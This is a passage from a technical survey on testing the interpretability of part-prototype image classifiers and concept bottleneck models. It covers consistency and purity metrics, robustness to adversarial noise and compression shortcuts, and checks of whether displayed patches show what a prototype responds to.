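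In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with clip art. One class contains pictures with a sun or a dog, and the other contains pictures with neither. A person would want one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. A network trained to represent images of the same class similarly can learn a single prototype for both and still classify every picture correctly.

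### The consistency score

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, replaced selected examples with a count over all prototypes. Their consistency score uses the 15 points that mark bird parts in CUB. For each prototype, they take these steps:

1. Collect the test photographs of the prototype's own species.
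2. In each photograph, enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the picture and find its peak.
3. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak and record which parts have their point inside it. This gives a vector o of 15 ones and zeros.
4. Average these vectors over the photographs. The result, a, gives the share of photographs in which the box contains each part.
5. Call the prototype consistent if the largest of the 15 shares is at least 0.8.

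The model's score is the share of its prototypes that pass:

consistency score = (number of prototypes with max(a) ≥ 0.8) / (number of prototypes)

Suppose a network has two prototypes for the red-bellied woodpecker and is tested on ten photographs. The table shows in how many photographs each part falls inside the box (the numbers are invented). The columns can add up to more than ten because one box can contain several parts.

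| Part | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Crown | 9 | 0 |
| Forehead | 6 | 0 |
| Left eye | 5 | 1 |
| Right eye | 3 | 0 |
| Nape | 3 | 0 |
| Left wing | 0 | 4 |
| Belly | 0 | 3 |
| Right leg | 0 | 2 |
| Tail | 0 | 2 |

Prototype A's largest share is 0.9, for the crown, so it is consistent. Prototype B's largest share is 0.4, for the left wing, so it is inconsistent. If the network had only these two prototypes, its consistency score would be 50 percent.

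Huang and colleagues show a similar pair of prototypes from a ProtoPNet-style network, both for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One matched the head, which was in its box in 97% of the photographs. The other moved between wing, belly and feet, and no part was in its box in more than about a third of the photographs.

### The stability score

A prototype should also stay in place when the picture changes in ways a person would hardly notice. To test this, Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and compute the vector of parts again. The stability score is the share of photographs in which the vector stays exactly the same, averaged over all prototypes:

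stability = average over prototypes of (photographs with o(x) = o(x + noise) / photographs)

After the noise, prototype A's box contains the same parts as before in six of the ten photographs. In three others, the box shifts slightly and still contains the crown, but gains or loses the forehead or an eye. In the last, it jumps from the crown to the tail. The prototype's stability is 0.6, even though the box left the head only once, because any change in the parts inside the box counts equally, whether the box shifts slightly or jumps to the tail.

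The formula also gives a perfect stability score to a prototype that always matches the background, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise and the two vectors are identical. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without the consistency score.

Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to disturb the prototype's similarity map. They report that the results agreed with those for random noise.

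### The 2023 benchmark

The 2023 conference version of this work compared five existing part-prototype networks on CUB, each with five image networks. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. ProtoPool shares prototypes between species. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to each other, and TesNet gives each species its own subspace of the feature space. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five image networks, in percent.

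| Model | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10–22 | 20–29 | 69–73 |
| ProtoPNet | 15–32 | 54–60 | 78–80 |
| ProtoPool | 32–49 | 55–63 | 78–82 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 40–61 | 54–65 | 78–83 |
| TesNet | 47–63 | 58–68 | 81–85 |
| Huang and colleagues' own network | 57–72 | 64–72 | 83–87 |

In the original ProtoPNet, between 68 and 85 percent of the prototypes did not stay on one part. By this measure, Chen and colleagues' examples weren't typical, though they may have been accurate.

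Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. First, features from the deep layers of a network may no longer line up with positions in the photograph, so a cell of the similarity map doesn't reliably correspond to the part underneath it. Second, the training objectives can conflict. One chipping sparrow prototype tended to match the wing, but training penalised it for matching the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. Their network addresses both problems, and the section on training covers such changes.

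Huang and colleagues also conclude that consistency and accuracy rise together, and their table supports this when one compares models. Within ProtoPNet, accuracy was higher on species with more consistent prototypes. But ProtoPNet had its highest consistency, 31.6 percent, with an image network that tied for its lowest accuracy. Combining five copies of Huang and colleagues' own network raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.5 percent but left consistency at 57 percent. Consistency therefore has to be measured separately, because an accurate network can still have prototypes that match different object parts in different images.

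### Part purity

Nauta and colleagues proposed a different measure along with PIP-Net, a network that treats each channel of its feature map as a prototype. They take the ten images with the highest score for a prototype and cut out the best-matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels in each. For every bird part, they count how many of the ten patches contain the part's centre. The highest count, divided by ten, is the prototype's part purity:

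part purity = max over parts of (top-ten patches that contain the part's centre / 10)

If eight of a prototype's ten best patches contain a beak and three contain an eye, its purity is 0.8. The model's purity score is the average over all prototypes its classifier uses.

On CUB test images, PIP-Net scored 0.93 with a ConvNeXt image network and 0.65 with ResNet. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which also used ResNet, scored 0.46 and 0.14. More than half of the ConvNeXt version's lead over ProtoPNet therefore came from the change of image network.

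Part purity and consistency differ in three ways that affect the result. Consistency uses every test photograph of one species, while purity uses only the ten strongest matches from any species. The consistency box covers about 10 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, while the purity patch covers 2 percent. Consistency scores each prototype as a pass or a fail, while purity averages the shares.

A prototype's score can depend heavily on which photographs are used. Suppose a prototype's ten strongest matches are all among the 30 test photographs of one species, and nine of them are on the beak. In the other 20 photographs, it lands on the beak only six times. Leaving box size aside, its purity is 0.9, but its share for the beak is 15/30, or 0.5, so it fails the consistency test. Someone who saw only the ten best patches, which are what papers usually show, would think the prototype represents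 a beak, even though it would often match a different part when the network explained its prediction for an ordinary photograph.

A low purity can also be misleading. In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta and colleagues note that some prototypes are so rare that fewer than ten patches match them, so weaker matches fill the rest of the ten. A patch that lies entirely on a wing can still count as a miss if the wing's centre is outside the patch.

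Some evidence suggests that purity measures something real, because it agrees with a filter that does not use part locations. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) presents a network that learns prototypes for groups of related species and filters out any prototype that matches only some of the species in its group. The prototypes it kept had an average purity of 0.77, compared with 0.29 for those it filtered out.

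### Newer networks and the 2025 re-evaluation

In *OPAL* (August 2026), Carretero, Angulo and colleagues published consistency and stability scores for seven networks on CUB. OPAL is their own network. ProtoPShare merges similar ProtoPNet prototypes, and LucidPPN separates colour from other features. The table also includes purity scores from Nauta and colleagues. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Part purity |
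|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 | 43 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 | 14 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 | 46 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 | 36 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 | 65 or 93 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 | – |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 | – |

Carretero and colleagues copied earlier results where available, so the rows don't all use the same image network. They describe OPAL as second best on both measures, but their table leaves out TesNet and the network by Huang and colleagues, which scored 62.1 percent for consistency with the same image network as the ProtoPNet result in this table. Progress on consistency since 2023 therefore looks modest. About half of the prototypes in PIP-Net and OPAL still fail the test.

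LucidPPN scores high, but during training it uses part masks from a separate part-discovery network, which Carretero and colleagues suggest may explain part of its lead. It is also less accurate than PIP-Net at naming species (81.5 against 84.3 percent). In an experiment on OPAL, removing two components lowered consistency by 10.2 points but accuracy by only 0.6 points, another case in which the prototypes changed with little effect on accuracy.

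Purity and consistency don't always rank models in the same order. ProtoPool is less pure than ProtoPNet but more consistent, and it was more consistent with all five image networks in the 2023 benchmark. This is probably because ProtoPool shares its prototypes between species. A prototype's ten best patches may then come from several species and show different parts, while the prototype stays on one part within each species.

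ProtoPShare has the lowest consistency in the table, but its stability is slightly higher than ProtoPNet's. A prototype can match a different object part in each photograph even if adding noise to a photograph doesn't change where it matches.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same image network and the same 7 by 7 grid. Consistency was generally low on CUB, though PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the other two. They conclude that a prototype may show a coherent concept in one photograph but typically corresponds to several concepts over the whole test set. They also note that PIP-Net's consistency was well below its published purity, which covers only the ten nearest images.

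Schlinge and colleagues' scores aren't comparable with those from the 2023 benchmark. They drew the box around the most relevant pixels in a heatmap, so its size varied. Their formula also averages over parts, whereas Huang and colleagues take the highest share. If that average includes parts the prototype never touches, a prototype that always lands only on the crown would score just 1/15. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the formula.

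The retrained networks were also less accurate than the originals. The retrained PIP-Net classified 74 percent of the birds correctly, partly because its grid was coarser than the original's, which has at least 26 by 26 cells. Schlinge and colleagues expected this drop and wanted to see whether the claimed properties hold when training is imperfect. Consistency does not seem to hold, though the changed formula makes it hard to tell how much was lost.

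A user may notice the problem without measuring it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that people frequently encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack a clear concept, and shows examples of prototypes whose patches depict different things.

### Purity on mammograms

Part purity needs only labelled regions, so it also works on images of things other than birds. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a public set of 3,103 mammograms. The set's radiological labels identify each lesion as a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit) and describe features such as its shape and margin.

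Pathak and colleagues first looked for prototypes with a lesion's centre in at least one of their ten best patches. Only 28 to 36 percent of the prototypes in the three networks they tested met this condition. The rest matched normal tissue, edges or the black background. For each prototype that did meet it, purity was the share of the ten patches that showed the most common type of lesion:

| Model | Prototypes that match a lesion | Purity for mass or calcification |
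|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 36% | 0.37 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 30% | 0.22 |
| PIP-Net | 28% | 0.31 |

BRAIxProtoPNet++ is a version of ProtoPNet for breast cancer. All three networks used ConvNeXt, the same image network PIP-Net used when it scored 0.93 on the CUB bird dataset. A high score on CUB evidently doesn't carry over to a medical task.

These low scores combine two faults, matching normal tissue and confusing the two lesion types, because both lower the purity. If three of the ten patches show a mass, one shows a calcification and six show normal tissue, the purity is 0.3, mainly because the prototype usually matches normal tissue. Reporting the share of patches with any lesion next to the purity would separate the two faults.

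Pathak and colleagues also counted how many different kinds of lesion the prototypes represented, which neither consistency nor purity measures. In one run of PIP-Net, 16 of 48 prototypes matched lesions, and these represented ten kinds. Zhu, Fan and colleagues observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes in this type of network usually focus on redundant concepts. A network whose ten prototypes per species all land on the beak would have a perfect consistency score while representing almost nothing about the rest of the bird.

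### How the settings affect the scores

If the peaks stay where they are, enlarging the box can raise the consistency score but never lower it, because the larger box still contains every part the smaller one did. A box the size of the whole photograph would contain every visible part, so nearly every prototype would pass.

Even a 72-pixel box is large enough to cover several neighbouring parts. Two peaks almost 72 pixels apart, about a third of the picture's width, can count as the same part if that part's point lies midway between them. A prototype that moves between the beak, the eye and the crown may therefore pass because the forehead is always in the box. Prototypes on the head are more likely to pass this way than those on the back or tail, which have fewer points nearby. CUB places seven of its 15 points on or around the head (the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes).

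Other settings can lower the scores of good prototypes. CUB marks left and right wings, legs and eyes separately, and the 15-part vector keeps that distinction. If half of the birds face left and half right, a prototype that always finds the nearer wing could have a share of only 0.5 for each wing and fail. Nauta and colleagues avoid this by merging left and right when they compute purity. The consistency formula, as written, also divides by all photographs of the species, including those in which a part is hidden. If the legs are hidden in three out of ten photographs, even a perfect leg prototype can't score above 0.7.

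Because the threshold is 0.8, raising every prototype's largest share from 0.79 to 0.81 would raise a network's score from zero to 100 percent. Chance also affects which prototypes pass, because CUB has only about 30 test photographs per species. A prototype that lands on the crown 70 percent of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in six. Reporting the average of the largest shares, or the score at several thresholds, would show whether a difference between two networks depends on the choice of threshold.

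Another useful control would be a fake prototype that always peaks at the centre of the image. Photographers tend to centre birds, and ProtoPNet's original training crops the photographs to the bird, so a box fixed at the centre might contain the same body part fairly often. A network's score would be evidence that its prototypes find parts only to the extent that it exceeds the fake prototype's score.

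The consistency score uses only photographs of the prototype's own species, so it leaves out the photographs for which explanations matter most. When a network mistakes a downy woodpecker for a red-bellied one, for example, the explanation shows red-bellied woodpecker prototypes matched to a downy woodpecker. A tester can include such cases by computing the same shares on the species that the network most often confuses with the prototype's own.

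All of these scores also rely on the assumption that the peak of the similarity map marks the pixels that produced the match. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) disputes this assumption, as the next section explains.

### Matching a part and matching an attribute

A prototype's activation may peak on the head in every photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker because it responds to the shape of the head, the long beak, or just a patch of red. These features nearly always occur together within one species, so the peak is in the same place whichever one the prototype has learned. Even a perfect consistency score therefore doesn't show whether the prototype detects the head or only the color red.

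A prototype can also have low part purity even though a person could easily name what it represents. Nauta and colleagues mention prototypes that seem to represent "anything bright blue", or things such as tree leaves. These prototypes have low part purity because they appear on many parts or on none. Part purity and consistency are tests for part concepts, so a low score is little evidence of whether a prototype represents a colour or a texture.

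One way to find out which attribute matters is to change it and measure the similarity again. Meike Nauta and co-authors proposed this in 2021, with separate changes to hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity between a woodpecker's head and the prototype is 6.5. If it falls to 2.0 when the hue changes, but only to 6.2 when the shape is distorted, the prototype depends mainly on colour. A short note beside the patch can report this, so that users don't have to guess what the two heads have in common.

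Schlinge and colleagues altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together, along with noise, blur and image compression, and measured how far each prototype's peak moved and how much its similarity changed. PIP-Net was the most robust of the three networks. This tests stability more broadly than adding noise alone, but identifying which attribute caused a change requires altering them one at a time. Robustness to colour shifts isn't always desirable, since a prototype for a red crown should respond less when the crown turns orange.

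LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture within the network itself. One branch learns shape and texture from a greyscale version of the photograph, and another handles only colour, so a user can see how much each contributed to a match. In LucidPPN's experiments, for example, colour was unimportant for identifying car models, which come in many colours. The separation is incomplete because greyscale still shows that a wing bar is lighter than the wing, and shape and texture remain mixed in one branch.

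If a dataset labels attributes, a tester can also compute purity for them. Pathak and colleagues did this for masses, and PIP-Net scored 0.35 for shape and 0.38 for margin. On CUB, a tester could use the crown colour that annotators recorded for the bird in each of the ten best patches, though those labels are noisy. If all ten birds belonged to one species, the score would not show whether the prototype responds to crown colour or to another feature of the species. Images like those in SUB, which change the crown and keep the rest of the bird, would separate the two. A prototype that responds equally to a blue and a yellow crown has learned the crown's location or shape, but not its colour.

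## Testing whether the displayed patch shows what a prototype responds to

The network compares vectors, and the patches are pictures drawn afterwards. Users nevertheless assume that a prototype matched the place where the patch is drawn, and the tests in the previous section rely on the same assumption.

The displayed patches can mislead in two ways. Patches with similar vectors may not look alike, or may look alike for a reason unrelated to the match. A vector may also depend on pixels far outside the patch shown for it.

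To draw a patch, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, smoothing between the cells, and draws a box around the highest 5 percent of values. It draws the prototype the same way, on the training photograph that supplied the vector. The resulting heatmap looks precise to the pixel but comes from only 49 numbers. The method also relies on the assumption that a cell in the top left corner of the grid describes the top left corner of the photograph.

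*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* examines this assumption by computing each cell's receptive field, the part of the photograph that can influence it. In most image networks used in earlier prototype papers, every cell can depend on every pixel. VGG19 has the smallest receptive field, which averages about 70 percent of the image. These are upper limits, and a network may still rely mainly on pixels near the patch, so one has to measure how much the other pixels matter.

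### Noise that moves a head to the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand a ProtoPNet only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person also get similar scores from the network. They tested both directions on CUB.

The first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. An algorithm then searched for noise that would lower the prototype's similarity to the head and raise it somewhere else, such as on the stomach, while changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could not see the noise, but the network now matched the head prototype to the stomach, in one example more strongly than it had originally matched the head. It still named the species correctly.

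To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues used 200 correctly classified photographs and the five most similar prototypes in each. They counted a success if the algorithm moved at least one of the five to any different place, which is a generous criterion. It succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with one image network (ResNet-18) and 93.0 percent with another (ResNet-34). Training the networks on images with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but also lowered species accuracy by about 20 points. The stability score also adds noise, but that noise is random and so unlikely to produce such a harmful pattern.

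### Compression that the display doesn't reveal

The second experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20 percent quality, and left the rest unchanged. After training, they tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

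| Image network | Accuracy, compressed as in training | Accuracy, original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Half of the species had the same photographs in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy came from the other half. If the two halves were equally accurate at first, accuracy on the species whose photographs had been compressed fell from about 80 percent to between 9 and 18 percent.

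In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the networks matched prototypes to sensible parts of the compressed photographs. Without compression, the similarities dropped sharply, and other prototypes often scored highest. A user who saw only the compressed versions would think the network had recognised a head, when the match also depended heavily on compression traces.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained networks on images compressed at random, regardless of species. The accuracies on the two test sets now differed by less than two points, and the similarities varied less, although some differences remained.

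### Changing only what lies outside the box

If a prototype responds only to what its box shows, changes elsewhere in the photograph should have no effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on the CUB test photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10 percent of values in its enlarged map. An algorithm then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible.

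They compared the photographs before and after with four measures, all of which would ideally be zero:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from wrong species that score higher than this one.
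- Accuracy change is the drop in species accuracy, in percentage points.

For example, if a box shifts sideways by a quarter of its width, the location change is 1 − 0.75/1.25, or 40 percent. If the similarity score for a woodpecker head falls from 6.5 to 5.2, the activation change is 20 percent.

The table shows the averages for four networks as usually trained and after the best version of a remedy that Sacha and colleagues propose.

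| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 8.2 → 2.5 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 4.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 5.8 → 1.9 |

ProtoPNet's boxes moved fairly little on average. A location change of 24 percent corresponds to a sideways shift of about a seventh of the box's width, though a few boxes may have moved much further. The drop in similarity is more serious than it looks because the scale is logarithmic. It would reduce a similarity of 6.5 to about 5.0, which means the squared distance between the vectors would more than quadruple.

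As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues have the network process each training photograph a second time with everything outside a prototype's most active region blacked out, and they penalize any difference between the similarity maps from the two passes. They also cover random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise.

ProtoPNet improved most, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76 percent. Using the random rectangles alone cut its activation change to 5.0 percent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 percent. It also avoided the second pass, which makes training about 40 percent longer. The remedy barely helped ProtoPool, whose boxes still moved almost as much as before.

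### Patches drawn in the wrong place

The displayed patch can also be in the wrong place on an unaltered photograph. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compared enlarged similarity maps with two methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among the features that contributed.

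They judged each method by its deletion curve, which takes three steps to compute:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance according to the method.
2. Black out the top 0.1 percent, then the top 0.2 percent, and so on up to 2 percent.
3. Each time, divide the new similarity at the original grid position by the old one.

If the method has found the pixels that matter, the ratio should fall quickly from 1 towards 0. In one example, blacking out the 0.5 percent of the image that PRP ranked highest left only 2 percent of the similarity. With SmoothGrads, the same drop required blacking out 1 percent of the image. Blacking out the pixels chosen by the enlarged map had almost no effect.

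A shorter version of the work, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds random maps for comparison. The table shows the average ratio over the curve on CUB (lower is better). Both networks used ResNet-50.

| | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, test patches | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
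| ProtoTree, prototypes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, test patches | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoTree's enlarged maps were hardly better than random ones. ProtoPNet's came much closer to matching those of the other methods, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted the patches with less than 5 percent of their area inside the bird's outline. With enlarged maps, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of its test patches fell below this threshold, compared with 0.5 percent of each with PRP. The enlarged maps might therefore mislead someone into thinking that ProtoTree recognises birds by the branches they sit on. The drawing method explains less of the problem in a ProtoPNet with VGG-19, where 15.4 percent of prototypes fell below the threshold with enlarged maps and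 10.0 percent still did with PRP.

The right patch size also varies between models. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted more of the image, ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost most of its similarity before 2 percent of the image was gone, but ProtoTree did so only at around 7 percent. The patches they drew covered 2 percent of the image, which is too small to show everything a typical ProtoTree prototype responds to.

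Deleting pixels tests whether they are necessary for the match, but not whether they are sufficient. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports the reverse test, which starts from a random image and restores the photograph's pixels in order of importance until the similarity recovers. In a network based on ResNet-18 with small receptive fields, this took 25.4 percent of the pixels when PRP ranked them and 96.8 percent when the enlarged map did. In a network based on ResNet-50, it took all the pixels with PRP. PRP is therefore better than enlarging the map in many cases, but its results also need checking.

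The same work proposes limiting the receptive field and displaying all of it, so that nothing outside the displayed patch can affect the match. With receptive fields covering about 10 percent of the image, small enough to show a single part, accuracy was 75.3 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for fields covering about 70 percent.

The drawing method also affects the consistency score from the previous section. Changing only the method of locating prototypes raised the score from 44.1 to 69.5 percent for one network based on VGG-16 and lowered it from 53.5 to 47.9 percent for the ResNet-50 network. Consistency scores are therefore hard to compare across networks unless the testers located the prototypes in the same way.

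### Transformers and car prototypes

Newer prototype networks often use vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) ran Sacha and colleagues' benchmark on their transformer, ProtoViT. It had a location change of 21.7 percent, an activation change of 2.9 percent and an accuracy drop of 2.6 points. They conclude that ProtoViT is at least as robust as older designs, but not completely robust. It beats the usual ProtoPNet on these measures, though its boxes move more than TesNet's.

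Other transformers may be less reliable. When Zhu and colleagues built a ProtoPNet on the transformer DINOv2, the strongest matches in two example photographs were mostly outside the object. One possible cause, described in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), is that the vector for a nearly uniform patch can carry information about the class of the whole image. A patch of sky might then match a prototype because its vector encodes the bird, and even a correctly placed box would mislead the user.

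Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, challenged the assumption that similar vectors come from similar-looking images. They trained ProtoViT on CUB, replaced each prototype with the most similar vector from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the model. The best of three versions still named 85.7 percent of the birds correctly, down from 87.2 percent with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell from 84.5 to 77.8 percent. In one explanation, a least auklet's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

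With prototypes from 13 bird species that are not in CUB, the best version reached 85.6 percent accuracy. This is possible because the final layer only needs similarities that differ between species, whatever the prototypes depict. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. Users would probably notice a prototype that showed a headlight, but they might not notice one that showed the wrong species of bird.

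Baniecki and Biecek also planted hidden triggers in medical PIP-Nets that changed the prediction without appearing in the explanation. They consider CBMs safer because labels fix the concepts, but they knew of no work that tested such triggers on CBMs.

Even well-drawn patches can be an incomplete explanation if a network displays only its strongest matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of penguin. A royal penguin's beak matches a prototype with a similarity of 8, and the class totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. In another image, the beak match is still the strongest at 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7. The totals become 115 and 137, so the prediction changes to emperor while the displayed match stays the same. Soria and colleagues compute sets of similarities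 that guarantee the prediction, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks. The guarantee covers the vectors, so a user still has to find out what they represent.

Only some researchers have changed how they show what a prototype responds to. Schlinge and colleagues replaced enlarged maps with PRP, partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' findings. But in August 2026, Carretero and colleagues still described the image patch at the peak as "the exact evidence" behind a score. The score is computed from the vector at that position, which may depend on other parts of the image.

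### Are manipulated images a fair test?

The 99.5 percent success rate shows how easily an attacker can move a match, but it is little evidence of how often displays mislead ordinary users. Ordinary photographs don't contain specially crafted noise, and such noise fools nearly all neural networks. Hoffmann and colleagues find the result unsurprising. Sacha and colleagues' figures are also closer to a worst case than to an average one.

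The JPEG experiment needs no attacker, but Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately linked compression to species. Similar links can arise by accident, for instance if most of the cancer patients in a dataset were scanned at one hospital and most of the healthy people at another. The experiment is good evidence that a prototype display can hide such a link, but it isn't evidence that networks trained on the usual CUB photographs rely on compression traces.

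The drawing errors are harder to dismiss, since Xu-Darme and colleagues found them in normally trained networks. Blacking out pixels is unnatural too, but they removed at most 2 percent of the image in the main comparison, and random deletions of the same size had much less effect than deletions guided by PRP.

### Checking a prototype display

Before using displayed patches to compute part purity or to ask people what a prototype means, a tester can take these steps:

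1. Find out how the patches were drawn. If the method only enlarges the similarity map, redraw them with PRP or SmoothGrads, or draw the whole receptive field if it is small.
2. Delete the patch and measure the drop in similarity, for both the prototype's training photograph and the test photograph. Compare it with deleting random pixels, and enlarge the patch if much of the similarity remains.
3. Keep the patch and cover everything else with grey. If the similarity falls a lot, repeat the test with ordinary backgrounds in case the grey itself is the cause.
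4. Compress the photographs, change their brightness slightly, and check whether the same prototypes still match best. Do this separately for each class and each source of images, so that an average doesn't hide a shortcut.
5. Look up the prototype's closest matches in unrelated photographs, such as cars. If headlights match as well as birds' eyes do, don't describe the prototype as an eye.
6. Report how many prototypes fail, and recompute any consistency or purity scores with the corrected locations.

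## Testing the name given to a concept after training

Someone who looks at a prototype's patches has to name what they show. Many newer CBMs give scores that are already named, such as "red crown: 0.8", although no person has marked which photographs the names apply to. Often the only evidence for the name is that "red crown" fitted some part of the model better than the other phrases on a list, but a user would naturally assume that the model has a concept of a red crown.

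### Why every concept gets a name

In most of these models, a concept is a direction u in the network's feature space, and images whose features point that way get a high score. A naming method has a list of words and a measure of how well each word w fits the direction:

name(u) = the word w with the highest fit(u, w)

This rule gives a name to every direction, even a random one, and the best match can look good by chance. Suppose the concept and all the words had random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of the CLIP output that DN-CBM uses. The cosine similarity between two such directions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The best match among 20,000 words would typically have a similarity of about 0.145, four standard deviations above the average. Real word vectors aren't random, so a tester should run the naming method on random directions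 to measure how good the best matches are by chance.

A few example images aren't enough to confirm a concept's name. A reader who sees five photographs of woodpeckers labeled "red crown" will notice the red crowns, but "barred back", "long beak" or "tree trunk" would fit the same photographs.

### From outlined regions to the nearest word

Network Dissection, which David Bau and co-authors introduced in 2017, names the units of an ordinary network. It uses images in which people have labelled about 1,200 objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, it takes these steps:

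1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
2. Enlarge the activation maps to the size of the images and mark the areas above that level.
3. For each labelled concept, divide the area shared by the marks and the concept's outlines by the total area that either covers, over the whole collection.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest ratio, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

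Suppose a unit marks 100,000 pixels and the outlines of bird heads cover 300,000, with 60,000 pixels in common (the numbers are invented). The ratio of shared pixels to all pixels covered by either is 60,000/340,000, or 0.18, so the unit is named a "bird head" detector. With a threshold of 0.04, it could keep that name if only about 15 percent of the pixels it marked were on heads, as long as no other concept had a higher ratio. The names are at least based on outlines that people drew, but a unit that responds to something nobody outlined gets the closest available name or none.

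CBMs with machine-written concepts replace the outlines with a vision-language model. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such CBM, LaBo. The language model GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, another model splits them into short phrases, and a text search deletes the class names. An algorithm then picks a fixed number of phrases per class, scoring a selection higher if CLIP associates its phrases with only a few classes and if together they cover the variety of the full list. The concept score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the phrase and the photograph, so no part of LaBo has to be trained to detect the concepts. A linear layer computes the class from these scores.

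LaBo averaged 85.7 percent accuracy across 11 datasets when trained on all the training images, compared with 87.4 percent for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With one training image per class, LaBo was more accurate, at 63.4 percent compared with 51.7 percent.

Label-free CBM also starts from a language model's list but can use any image network. CLIP first scores every training image for every phrase on the list. A new layer on top of the image network then learns to reproduce these scores, using a loss that gives most weight to the images with the strongest scores. If the layer reproduces the scores badly, a name can be wrong even where CLIP was right. Finally, a linear layer with few nonzero weights predicts the class.

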